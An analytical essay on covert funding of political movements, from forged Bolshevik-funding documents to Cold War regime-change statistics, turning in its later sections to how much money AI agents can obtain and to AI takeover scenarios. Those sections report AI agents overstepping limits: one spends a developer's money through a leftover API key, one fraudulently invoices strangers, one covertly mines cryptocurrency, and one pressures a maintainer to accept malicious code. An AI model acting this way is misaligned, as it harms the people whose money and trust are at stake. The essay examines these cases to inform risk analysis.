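He opposed the Bolsheviks, and none of this was support for them. But a report called *Bolshevism and Judaism*, which reached the American government in late 1918, accused him and his partners of planning the revolution. The report, which historians usually attribute to Boris Brasol, a Russian monarchist in New York, contained no bank records.

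The most popular figure, $20 million from Jacob Schiff to the Bolsheviks, comes from a 1949 New York gossip column that attributed it to his grandson. No payment record supports it. At the 1917 exchange rate, that sum was about 115 million marks, nearly three times what Germany had set aside for all its political work in Russia by January 1918.

Another long-repeated story involves a smaller sum. In 1917 an informant for British intelligence reported that Trotsky was sailing from New York with $10,000 from pro-German sources. The British arrested him in Canada and found no such money on him or his companions.

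Antony Sutton, a British-born economist, argued more broadly in *Wall Street and the Bolshevik Revolution* (1974) that American financiers supported the Bolsheviks to gain control of the Russian market. He used many genuine documents and rejected the claim of a Jewish conspiracy, which sets him apart from the forgers. American businessmen certainly dealt with the Bolsheviks once they ruled Russia, but his argument is weak because these later dealings do not show who helped the Bolsheviks take power.

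His use of William Boyce Thompson is a good example. A newspaper reported in February 1918 that Thompson had given the Bolsheviks a million dollars for propaganda in Germany and Austria. Thompson's well-documented gift of a million dollars went to the Bolsheviks' socialist opponents the previous autumn. Even if he also gave a million to the Bolsheviks, he did so after the revolution and for use in other countries.

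### How these stories served antisemites

The story about Schiff let antisemites claim that Jewish bankers and Jewish revolutionaries, who had opposite interests, were secretly working together. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged plan for Jewish world domination first published in Russia in 1903, had already made the same claim. The Nazis later used it to present communism as a Jewish plot. Similarly, the "Sidney Warburg" book let people blame Jews for Hitler while he was persecuting them.

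Two brothers of the Hamburg banker Max Warburg had become partners in Kuhn, Loeb, and one of them had married Schiff's daughter. Anyone who believed the forged letter about Trotsky's account could therefore connect Trotsky to Schiff through that marriage.

Official and respectable publications encouraged this kind of thinking. The Committee on Public Information's notes describe Karl Radek as a "clever Polish-Austrian Jew" and mention that Grigory Zinoviev was Jewish. *German Gold for Lenin* calls Alexander Helphand a "German Jew" and adds the Jewish surnames of other Bolsheviks. A man's religion had no bearing on whether a bank had paid him.

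### Why the stories survive

Forged evidence of secret financing often seems plausible because it resembles real secret dealings. Germany did let Lenin cross its territory and did set aside money for subversion in Russia, so a forged receipt seems to fill in a missing detail. The History News Network article that exposes the Sisson papers also states as fact that Germany sent the Bolsheviks millions of marks during the war. That is probably right for 1918 but much less certain for the period before they took power.

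Calling a popular movement a foreign plot is also useful because it lets accusers avoid asking why people joined. Hamilton and Georgacopoulos (2021), in *The Sisson Documents and their ‘distinguished place’ in the history of disinformation*, argue that the forged documents strengthened the Wilson administration's existing story that the Bolsheviks were German stooges. The Bolsheviks' defenders could use the forgeries too, since exposing them made later accusations easier to dismiss.

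Forgeries can also keep circulating after they have been exposed. In February 2017 the website of the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* presented one of the Sisson papers as proof that the West had financed the revolution. Other writers cite copies in a Moscow archive as if being held there proved them genuine.

### When a forgery seems to clear the accused

The Sisson papers are forged, but the Bolsheviks may still have taken German money. At most, the forgery suggests that the forgers had no better evidence to sell.

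Kennan's study showed that a document used as evidence against the Bolsheviks was false. In the same year, a genuine document supporting the case against them came out, the German foreign minister's secret message about *Pravda*. Kennan himself thought the Bolsheviks might have received German subsidies in the summer and autumn of 1917.

Kozlov and Korneev are right about the forgeries but go too far in calling the idea of foreign money for *Pravda* groundless. They have some good evidence of self-financing. *Pravda*'s press fund recorded 9,039 roubles for a single day in April 1917, including 2,333 from one factory. But donations from workers do not rule out a subsidy as well. Similarly, Fritz Thyssen did give the Nazis money, even though his memoir is unreliable.

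### Checking a new claim

These checks will catch most bad evidence of secret funding:

1. Find the earliest version of the story, and find out who released it and whether anyone paid for it.
2. Look for the original document. If only copies exist, compare their dates, names and currencies.
3. Check details that a forger might overlook, such as the calendar, the name of the office and the typewriter.
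4. Find out whether the supporting documents came through the same seller. If they did, their agreement is worth very little.
5. Compare the sum with what the movement was spending and owed at the time.
6. Remove every doubtful document and see what evidence is left. Sometimes there is nothing, as with "Sidney Warburg", but in Lenin's case there are still the German files.

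## How often does covert foreign backing achieve what the sponsor wants?

Between 1947 and 1989 the United States made 64 secret attempts to decide who governed another country. The people it backed took power in 25 of them, or 39%. O'Rourke (2018) compiled this count from declassified files for *Covert Regime Change*. Its great advantage over histories of famous revolutions is that it includes the failures.

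### Sixty-four attempts

O'Rourke, an American political scientist, searched national archives and presidential libraries and accepted a case only when she had at least three primary documents. She left out some coups that people often blame on the CIA, such as those in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976, because she concluded that American officials took no active part. She also counted campaigns rather than individual plots, so three coups that the United States encouraged in Guatemala in 1954 count as one case.

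By her definition, a campaign succeeded if the forces that Washington backed came to power while it was under way. Results varied enormously by method:

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Backing a military coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
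| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The attempts add up to 75 because some campaigns used more than one method.

The 11% success rate for arming dissidents overstates how well the method works by itself. In two of the successes, Guatemala and Nicaragua, the United States also promoted a coup or interfered in an election. Arming dissidents succeeded without these other methods only in Afghanistan and Chad. The Afghan operation cost more than $6.6 billion during the 1980s.

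O'Rourke attributes the failures to a conflict between size and secrecy. Dissidents who are weak compared with their government need a lot of help, but every extra recruit or shipment makes discovery more likely. One CIA officer estimated a 50% chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people. If each recruit carried the same independent risk, a network of fifty would have had about a 3% chance of avoiding penetration.

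The record on coups is weak evidence that US backing helped. About 48% of all coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, and at that rate, thirteen attempts would produce nine or more successes about one time in ten by luck. Washington also presumably preferred plotters who were already likely to succeed.

The election results have a similar weakness, because American-backed parties in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls, and some of these campaigns only helped a governing party stay in office. Excluding the four campaigns in those countries lowers the overall success rate from 39% to 35%. American help is more likely to have been decisive in Chile in 1964, where it paid for more than half of Eduardo Frei's winning presidential campaign. O'Rourke gives the sum as at least $20 million, whereas a Senate investigation in 1975 found only about $2.6 million in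 direct CIA support.

### What the winners did for Washington

Sponsors that wanted a friendly government found it easier to install one than to keep it friendly. O'Rourke finds that roughly half the governments that came to power this way later fell to assassination, revolution, war or another coup. Some of their successors were more hostile to the United States than the original government had been.

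By her definition, a disaster can therefore count as a success. South Vietnam in 1963 is one of the 25 because the generals Washington encouraged overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem. The coup was supposed to stabilise the country so that the Americans could leave, but it threw South Vietnamese politics into disorder and drew the Americans further into the war. Germany's backing of the Bolsheviks would count as a success by the same definition.

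She also looked at military disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force short of war. An ordinary country had about a 5% chance of such a dispute with the United States within ten years. The chance was about 6% after a successful covert operation and 50% after a failed one, so even when an operation succeeded, the new government was no less likely than an ordinary one to have a dispute with the United States.

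That last figure is hard to interpret because the United States chose its targets from among countries it was already quarrelling with. O'Rourke compared each target with two similar countries that the United States had left alone, matching them on military strength, alliances, earlier disputes and other factors. Failed operations were still associated with more disputes, while successful ones had no clear effect. This is plausible because in more than 70% of the cases somebody publicly accused the United States at the time, so the surviving leader usually had a good idea who had tried to remove him.

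About 40% of targeted countries had a civil war within ten years, compared with 20% of other countries. When targeted countries were matched with similar untargeted ones, only failed operations were still linked to civil war.

### Three points of the vote

Helping a party win an election is a more modest goal, and there are far more cases to study. Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* identifies 117 interventions by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000, in about one of every nine competitive national elections. Nearly two-thirds were covert, such as secret campaign funding, and the rest were open, such as public threats to cut off aid.

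To estimate their effect, he started with a standard model that predicts the governing party's share of the vote from factors such as its previous result, economic growth and the number of parties. He added a variable for foreign help, positive if it favoured the government and negative if it favoured a challenger. In the 698 elections with enough data, foreign help added about three percentage points to the vote share of the side that received it.

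Levin estimates that open help added 5.4 points and secret help 2.3. He suggests that an open sponsor can offer more and can address voters directly, while a secret one must keep its help small enough to hide. That explanation is plausible, but the estimate for secret help is not statistically distinguishable from zero in his main model, and a rough calculation from his margins of error suggests that the gap between the two could also be due to chance.

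Levin disputes the objection that great powers simply back likely winners. He argues that such candidates tend to refuse foreign help because it brings obligations and the risk of a scandal. In Venezuela in 1958, a candidate who was confident of victory turned down an American offer. Sponsors also do not want to waste money on hopeless causes. Most interventions should therefore happen in close races, where a few points matter most.

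He also reran the analysis on 139 elections matched for conditions such as economic growth, and the estimated effect rose slightly, to between 3.5 and 4.1 points. The estimated effect of secret help was now about three points and statistically significant. This is decent evidence against the objection, though matching can't account for facts that researchers haven't recorded, such as a candidate's private polling or a sponsor's hunch about which way a race is moving.

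Levin's and O'Rourke's results are compatible, though the two seem to disagree about whether sponsors pick winners. A three-point gain doesn't change the outcome for a party that is ten points ahead or one that is heading for a heavy defeat. In India in 1977, Levin estimates that secret Soviet help saved Indira Gandhi's Congress party perhaps eleven seats, in an election where it lost more than 150. In West Germany in 1972, he thinks Soviet help kept Willy Brandt's party ahead of its main rival.

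Levin, in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, gives Yugoslavia in 2000 as another case where meddling decided the election. The United States promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milosevic lost, and his opponent won outright in the first round. Levin estimates that the result would have been nearly even without the meddling, which might have let Milosevic steal the election. But this estimate comes from applying Levin's average effect of meddling to Yugoslavia, so the case illustrates his finding but is not independent evidence for it.

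Sponsors also depend heavily on the people they help. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's interview *Inside Jobs*, Levin explains that foreigners rarely know which messages will move which voters, so they need a local party to tell them. In a country's first competitive elections, nobody has that knowledge yet, and foreign help has reduced the favoured side's vote share by about 6.7 points on average. He expects AI to make fake news easier to produce but not to replace this local knowledge. He also finds that great powers can rarely create a significant party abroad from scratch, which is evidence against the idea that a rich patron could create a mass movement.

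### What campaign money buys

Research on ordinary campaign spending has the same problem of cause and effect, because donors like to give to winners. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt partly avoided this by studying American congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending, at 1990 prices, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was about zero. Spending has more effect where voters know little about the candidates, as in primaries and races for minor offices.

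White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, tracked the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By the morning after the vote, the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided so far. Across those twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

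*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI groups lost. The industry already knew it was unpopular. In the last week of October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the groups changing tactics in response to hostility from voters in both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped decide important races.

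The money may still have had some effect in these losses. It was a very good year for Democrats, and a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by eight without help. But the losses do show how little a large budget can do against a strong public mood. Most of the races the groups entered were safe seats, and White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. Counting all the victories together therefore makes the money look powerful despite a poor record.

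### Money and guns for rebels

Foreign states have taken sides in most modern civil wars, and their help often keeps rebels fighting without bringing them victory. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) find in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* that wars are less likely to end when rebels receive money and guns. They argue that rebels can spend cash on almost anything, so the government can't tell how strong the rebels have become, and the two sides find it harder to agree on a settlement.

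Wars in which rebels receive foreign money are less than half as likely to end as wars in which they receive other kinds of support, according to Peace Science Digest's summary, *External Support and Civil War Termination*. Foreign troops fighting for the rebels, however, shorten wars. Money is far easier to send secretly than an army, so a sponsor who wants to stay hidden is more likely to give the kind of help that prolongs the fighting.

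Whether a twenty-year stalemate counts as failure depends on what the sponsor wanted. It would disappoint a state that hoped to put its friends in power, but it may satisfy one that wanted to exhaust a rival, as Germany did when it armed its enemies' subjects in the First World War.

A sponsor can help a movement win and then lose influence over it. Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila's rebels take over Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, in May 1997, and Rwanda admitted its part only afterwards. Many Congolese saw Kabila as a foreign puppet. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops out, and within days his former sponsors were backing a new rebellion against him.

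### The parties Moscow paid for

The Soviet Union funded communist parties in Western democracies for most of the Cold War, but those in Britain, France and Italy never led a national government in that time. The American party, which took Soviet money for almost seventy years, had the least chance of doing so.

The Communist Party of Great Britain was not much stronger. Reuben Falber, one of its officials, admitted in 1991 that he had collected cash from the Soviet embassy for about two decades, up to £100,000 in one year. The party's best general election result was two seats in 1945, before those payments began. The Soviet money helped it pay for staff and offices, but it still attracted few voters.

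Italy's Communist Party was a mass movement, with about two million members in the late 1940s and 34% of the vote at its peak in 1976. Its rivals also had a much richer sponsor, the United States. The American effort to keep the party out of power in 1948 cost about $2.9 billion in today's money, according to the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, and covert American funding continued for years. The Italian case is weak evidence that Soviet money had no effect, because American money may have partly offset it.

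Soviet funding of the Italian Communist Party is better evidence about whether money buys obedience. The party condemned the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in 1976 its leader, Enrico Berlinguer, said he felt safer inside NATO. Moscow still kept paying for some years. It may have valued having a large party in a NATO country, even a disobedient one, or hoped to keep some influence over it. Either would have been a reasonable aim, though much more modest than revolution.

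### Why clients disappoint their sponsors

Economists call this kind of trouble the principal–agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act for it, but the agent has its own aims and knows more about the job. In a 2010 article, the political scientist Idean Salehyan applied the idea to rebels. A state that fights through them spares its own soldiers but gives up some control.

Sponsors struggle to supervise their clients when they have poor information, especially when everything is secret. The client writes the reports and soon learns which ones bring in money, as the Comintern's paymaster in China complained. A sponsor can pay in small instalments and demand receipts, but close supervision takes time, sometimes loses the client's goodwill, and creates more messages for the police to intercept.

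The sponsor has even less control once the client wins. O'Rourke argues that new leaders face the same pressures as the people they replaced. If the army or voters kept the old government from giving up an alliance, they can constrain the new one too. The new leader can break his promises to the sponsor, or keep them and look like a puppet. She finds that the only leaders who served Washington for long were those who still depended on American aid to stay in power.

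A client that needs constant help will probably obey its sponsor but will probably also lose, while one strong enough to win can soon find other income and rely less on the sponsor, as Chiang Kai-shek did when his Soviet-trained regiments captured the tax revenues of southern China. Sponsors do best when the client already wants the same thing for its own reasons, as Mussolini did when Britain paid him.

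### Counting only the winners

The Bolsheviks, Fascists, Nazis and Chinese Communists are famous because they won, which makes them a misleading sample. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 small radical movements. Two hundred are promising, perhaps because the state they oppose is falling apart, and each has a 10% chance of taking power. The other 800 each have a 1% chance. Suppose also that funding does not change these chances. Sponsors can often recognise a promising movement, so they fund 160 of the 200 promising ones and only 200 of the other 800.

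| Movements | Funded | Winners among them | Not funded | Winners among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 160 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Unpromising | 200 | 2 | 600 | 6 |
| All | 360 | 18 | 640 | 10 |

Of the 360 movements that received secret funding, 342 failed, and the money made no difference to the 18 that won. A historian who studies only the 28 winners could easily overestimate the power of secret money, because 18 of them, or 64%, had a secret sponsor.

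Including failed movements helps but doesn't solve the problem. Funded movements won 5% of the time and unfunded ones 1.6%, so funding still appears to triple a movement's chances. This apparent effect disappears only when the historian compares promising movements with each other, because 10% of those won whether or not they were funded. Levin and O'Rourke each use matching to try to make this comparison with real cases.

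Success rates can also understate the effect of foreign money if sponsors mostly back groups that were likely to fail. This may partly explain why American support for armed dissidents has such a dismal record, since many of those groups were fighting Soviet-backed police states and would have had almost no chance alone.

### Operations nobody found

All these counts leave out operations that are still secret. If O'Rourke overlooked ten American operations, the true success rate would be between 34%, if all ten failed, and 47%, if all ten succeeded. She thinks the missing ones are mostly small failures, partly because the CIA's internal reviews, which were not written for the public, contain no successes that she had missed. Levin makes a similar case for his list. Many of his sources, such as the notes that a KGB archivist smuggled to the West, became public against the agency's wishes,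 so nobody could have released only the successes.

Both arguments are good for the United States and reasonable for the Soviet Union. Neither covers sponsors whose files are still closed, or private patrons, who may keep no files. The American cases also leave out secret help to friendly governments already in power, except at elections. Successes of that kind would be hard to count, because success would mean that nothing happened.

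A more serious limit is that movements that start with almost nothing hardly appear in the data. Great powers usually back generals, established parties and rebels who already have some following. No comparable list exists of groups of fifty people that received a little money from a foreign agent, or that asked for some and were refused, and groups of that size leave the fewest records when they fail. Yet early money might matter most to them, as the Chinese Communists' unpaid train fares suggest.

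## How much money can AI systems obtain and spend today?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own using a browser, email and other software. By late 2026 they had handled sums as large as some of the subsidies in the earlier sections. Nearly all of that money belonged to a person or a company, and the agents had earned very little of it.

### Spending a user's money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers personal agents called Dots. A Dot might detect that a user's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. On 13 November 2026, the company gave Dots a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the agent never gets the user's card details and that every purchase needs a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan.

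OpenAI first offered its wallet to American subscribers on the Pro plan. On 2 December it extended the wallet to eligible American users of the cheaper Plus plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). The same article mentions a new test, based on more than ten million real interactions, in which even the best models failed more than a third of everyday agent tasks.

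Meta's rival agent, Muse, works under a similar rule. It can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even when the user has saved a payment method. Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026) reports that Muse can pay at shops that use Shopify's checkout, but that Amazon blocks it.

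These rules will probably loosen. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or time (Steele 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

AI agents can already spend a user's money without approval if they can read a key to a paid account. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that used up its subscription quota and then wrote a program that ran up $453 in a day. The program used an API key that the developer had left in the project folder. Such a key lets any program that has it buy computing on the owner's account. This is one user's story, but the agent needed only that key to spend the money, without a break-in or a bank account.

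### Earning it

On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let three leading models start five businesses each. Andon supplied $1,000 per business, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a browser. The models had to think of something to sell and could not send unsolicited messages to find customers.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen businesses lost money, with 12 sales worth $825.91 and total losses of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's loss, from $18 to $503. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it took in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent the least.

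A trial longer than 77 hours is a fairer test, since few human businesses make a profit that quickly either. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known longer trial. In the first phase, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, although customers could still manipulate it and it ran into legal problems. The sums were small, and according to a summary of *Project Vend*, the shop had at one point reached $2,649 of a $15,000 target for the quarter.

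Anthropic's shop also had an easy market because the people in its building found it amusing. Andon has since tried ordinary retail. *World's first AI store manager* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000 for a shop in San Francisco and used it to rent premises, bargain with suppliers and hire staff. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* repeated a local reporter's view that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

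Agents do much better with simulated customers than with real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, the best model finished with an average balance of $15,514.70. The simulation leaves out many things that make real shops fail, such as indifferent passers-by. It may still be the better guide to future real-world results, since Anthropic's shop went from loss to profit within months.

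### Receiving gifts

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X, shows that an AI can attract a rich patron. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, let it post there in 2024. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after they exchanged posts. In the autumn an anonymous admirer of its jokes launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and people sent some to the chatbot's wallet. Marino and Juels (2025) report in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that the chatbot promoted GOAT, which raised the value of its holding above $1 million.

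Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the chatbot could not spend the money on its own. The million dollars was the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which overstated the cash available because selling a large share of a joke currency drives its price down. GOAT later lost most of its value. The $50,000 from a single donor, Andreessen, is a better measure of what the chatbot raised. He gave it openly and was probably paying for entertainment.

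### Theft and fraud

An agent may also try to take money dishonestly without anyone telling it to. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck cancelled the invoices. The seven agents, one of which paused itself for over 40 hours, earned no revenue, spent $360 and used about $2,800 worth of computing.

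Bottleneck's agents earned less than Andon's, even though Andon's had worked under rules that protected customers and Bottleneck's had far fewer restrictions, so dishonesty alone evidently didn't help. The fraud was also crude, and a more capable system might choose a kind less likely to prompt a complaint.

Marino and Juels give another example of unprompted misconduct. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, in effect taking computing power and turning it into money. Agents are also easy to rob. An attacker secretly gave a command to AIxbt, an agent that held cryptocurrency, and it sent him $100,000.

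### What stands between an AI and a bank account

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own money or be bound by a contract. A person or company has to own the money and enter the contracts instead. When Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, the company signed the lease itself and then handed the running of the business to an AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

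A company is a legal person, and an AI agent can act for one. Meow, an American financial technology firm, sells accounts designed for this. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertises that an agent can form a limited liability company and open its bank account in one conversation. Meow's guides describe more human involvement. *The One-Prompt Business* says that a person completes the identity check and reviews the permissions, and the agent then gets a key that lets it read the account and request payments up to set limits. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* lists the documents a bank asks for, including an agreement naming who has authority to sign. The Paypers reports that the agent cannot move money alone by default and never sees the account number.

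Claw Times reports that an AI agent named Manfred owns a company, set up through a service called ClawBank. This is probably a marketing claim that the law doesn't support, because only a legal person can own a company or a bank account. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American company could be left with no human members and be bound by its charter to follow a program's decisions. If courts accepted that, the software could control and spend the company's money without owning it.

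Even if an agent had a company and a signatory, a bank could still query a strange payment, freeze the account or reverse the transfer. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a deal between OpenAI and Visa under which users can set spending caps and restrict which merchants an agent may pay, while Visa handles fraud detection and refunds. These controls are better suited to catching an agent's mistakes than to stopping an agent that has persuaded the account holder to approve whatever it asks for, because the payment then looks like any other.

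### What cryptocurrency changes

Using cryptocurrency does not require a bank. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it. A program can create a wallet in a moment, without a passport or signature. Marino and Juels argue that a few technical properties of cryptocurrency give AI agents ways to do harm that they would not have with ordinary money.

- No institution sits in the middle of a payment, so generally nobody can halt one or freeze an account.
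- Nobody can reverse a payment once the network has recorded it.
- The public record shows addresses, not names, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether a wallet belongs to a person or a program.

Agents can also use smart contracts, programs stored on the same network that hold money and release it when set conditions are met. A stranger could work for an AI without trusting it to pay, because the contract would release the money once the work was delivered.

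Intervention is still possible. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars must often identify their customers, and issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze those tokens. Marino and Juels point out that users avoid these checks by choosing lax exchanges or mixing their coins with other people's. In their account of these properties, they say less about a more basic obstacle, which is that an agent has to run on a computer, and whoever owns or rents that computer can usually switch it off or copy the key.

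Irreversible payments can also hurt the agent that makes them. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 when trying to tip $100. A bank might have stopped or reversed the payment.

### Beside the historical sums

The table compares these amounts with three subsidies from earlier sections. The older sums are adjusted for consumer prices to 2025 dollars. The lire and marks are converted at about $1.13 to the euro, and the yuan figure uses the roughly nineteenfold rise in American prices since 1922.

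| Sum | Rough value in dollars | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist central office, spending in nine months of 1921–22 | 180,000 | The party, on Moscow's terms |
| British payments to Mussolini, one year | 570,000 | Mussolini |
| Moor's contribution to the Bolsheviks' Stockholm bureau | 760,000 | The bureau |
| Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip | 450,000 | The agent, until it sent the money |
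| Luna's budget for the San Francisco shop | 100,000 | The agent, on Andon's behalf |
| Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal | 50,000 | Ayrey |
| Andon's stake in fifteen businesses | 15,000 | The agents, on Andon's behalf |
| Those businesses' revenue | 826 | The agents, on Andon's behalf |

People have therefore already trusted software with sums like those that kept a small party's office open or supported a struggling newspaper. An AI would not need new financial technology to obtain such a sum.

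Earning as much as the Chinese party's office spent would be much harder. At the rate of Andon's trial, the agents would have to repeat the trial about 218 times to take in that much, and they would lose money each time. They also depended on their backer about as heavily as the party did. Andon's stake made up 95% of the money that went into the fifteen businesses, though most of it was still unspent at the end, and Moscow supplied 94% of the Chinese office's funds.

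The comparison overstates how much money the agents have, because it counts money they only handle. Mussolini could spend his £100 a week however he liked, and Britain could only stop the next payment, whereas Andon could close Luna's account the same afternoon. The list also favours spectacular cases, since a misdirected $450,000 makes the news and an agent that does nothing with $300 usually does not. Cryptocurrency holdings would also sell for less than their value on paper.

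In other ways the table understates the agents' abilities. Most of these trials lasted only days. The agents also worked separately, whereas copies of one model could in principle pool many sums, each too small for a bank to notice. An AI that wanted funds for its own purposes could also get them without running a profitable business if it found a willing donor or a careless account holder.

Comparing budgets by wages instead of prices gives a different result. The Chinese party's first budget would have employed one person for almost 59 years at the 25 yuan a month that its headquarters staff later earned. Today $180,000 would employ an American earning $60,000 a year for three years. An AI hiring people in a rich country would therefore need far more money than the table suggests, but it would need fewer employees, because it could do the writing, translating and bookkeeping itself for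 the cost of the computing.

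## Would a misaligned AI resemble the poor movement or its paymaster?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Writers who fear that one could take power from people often compare it to Hitler or Lenin, who started with very little. But the plans they imagine for it often look more like those of the German Foreign Ministry in the First World War, which had resources to give and looked for people whose aims suited Germany's.

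### Hitler, Lenin and Cortés as precedents

The *Superintelligence FAQ* attributes Hitler's conquests to "his skill at oratory and his understanding of people's darkest prejudices". This leaves out the army that paid him for his first six months in politics and the court that let him off lightly in 1924. For gaining money, its example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. Nakamoto is a good example of getting rich anonymously from almost nothing, but not of buying influence, since nearly all the coins thought to be Nakamoto's have never moved.

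*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came out of a conversation in San Francisco, in which a friend of the author argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, where society notices new tricks and pushes back. The author offered Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte as counterexamples. But the AI in the post picks "a portfolio of human proxies", helps them towards power and puts more effort into those who make progress. This is unlike what any of the three men did and closer to what Germany did, since it had a portfolio of this kind that included Lenin.

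The conquistadors relied on other people even more. According to AI Impacts, Cortés landed with about 500 men in 1519 and made his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army at most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the piece and stresses that he is no historian, suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge. He accepts that Cortés may have needed to claim that he represented a powerful state before anyone would listen to him.

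*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. This is a poor example of a rise from nothing, because the plotters already commanded an army. The United States also backed Allende's opponents, spending about $8 million on covert action in Chile in the three years before the coup, although a Senate inquiry found no evidence of direct US involvement in the coup.

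Other scenarios start with powerful people. *AI-enabled coups* is about a small group using AI to seize a country, and argues that the same dangers largely apply to an AI acting for itself. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI is a political adviser, and the author stresses that the CEO already has power and prestige and "is not some random guy".

### Why would an AI want money or allies?

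*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an early and careful version of the argument. It starts with a system that makes plans and understands how the world works. If some of the system's goals are not what its designers intended, it will by default have a reason to seek money, computing power and influence over people, because these help achieve almost any goal.

Not every misaligned AI would seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly cuts off one town during storms. This does harm, but the AI would be seeking power only if it did something like break into other computers to improve its planning or resist engineers trying to take back the grid.

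He thinks a power-seeking AI might get money by investing, selling services, stealing or influencing rich people. It might get human help through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It might also strengthen particular parties, companies or dictators, which would make it a donor as well as a fundraiser.

The evidence so far is suggestive but limited. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which AIs playing hide-and-seek learned to seize boxes and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. He admits that the game was very simple and that it is unclear how far ahead the AIs planned.

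The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a more recent case, in which agents acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. Pinsent Masons reports 19 such instances and says that in the worst one an agent invented online identities to press a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. Nobody had told the agent to use people in this way. But it was trying to pass a test, and the institute had turned off some safety filters, so this is weak evidence that an AI would look for political allies.

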